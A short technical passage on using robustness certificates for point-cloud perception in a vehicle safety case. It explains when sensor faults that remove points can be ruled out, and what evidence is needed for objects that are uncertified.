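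If a sensor fault never removes more than 20 points from an object and a valid certificate covers the removal of any 30, the fault cannot change the answer for that object, so there is no need to estimate how often it occurs. For broken and undecided objects, a safety case needs an estimate of how often the harmful changes occur and evidence that something else, such as another sensor or an emergency brake, will prevent an accident.
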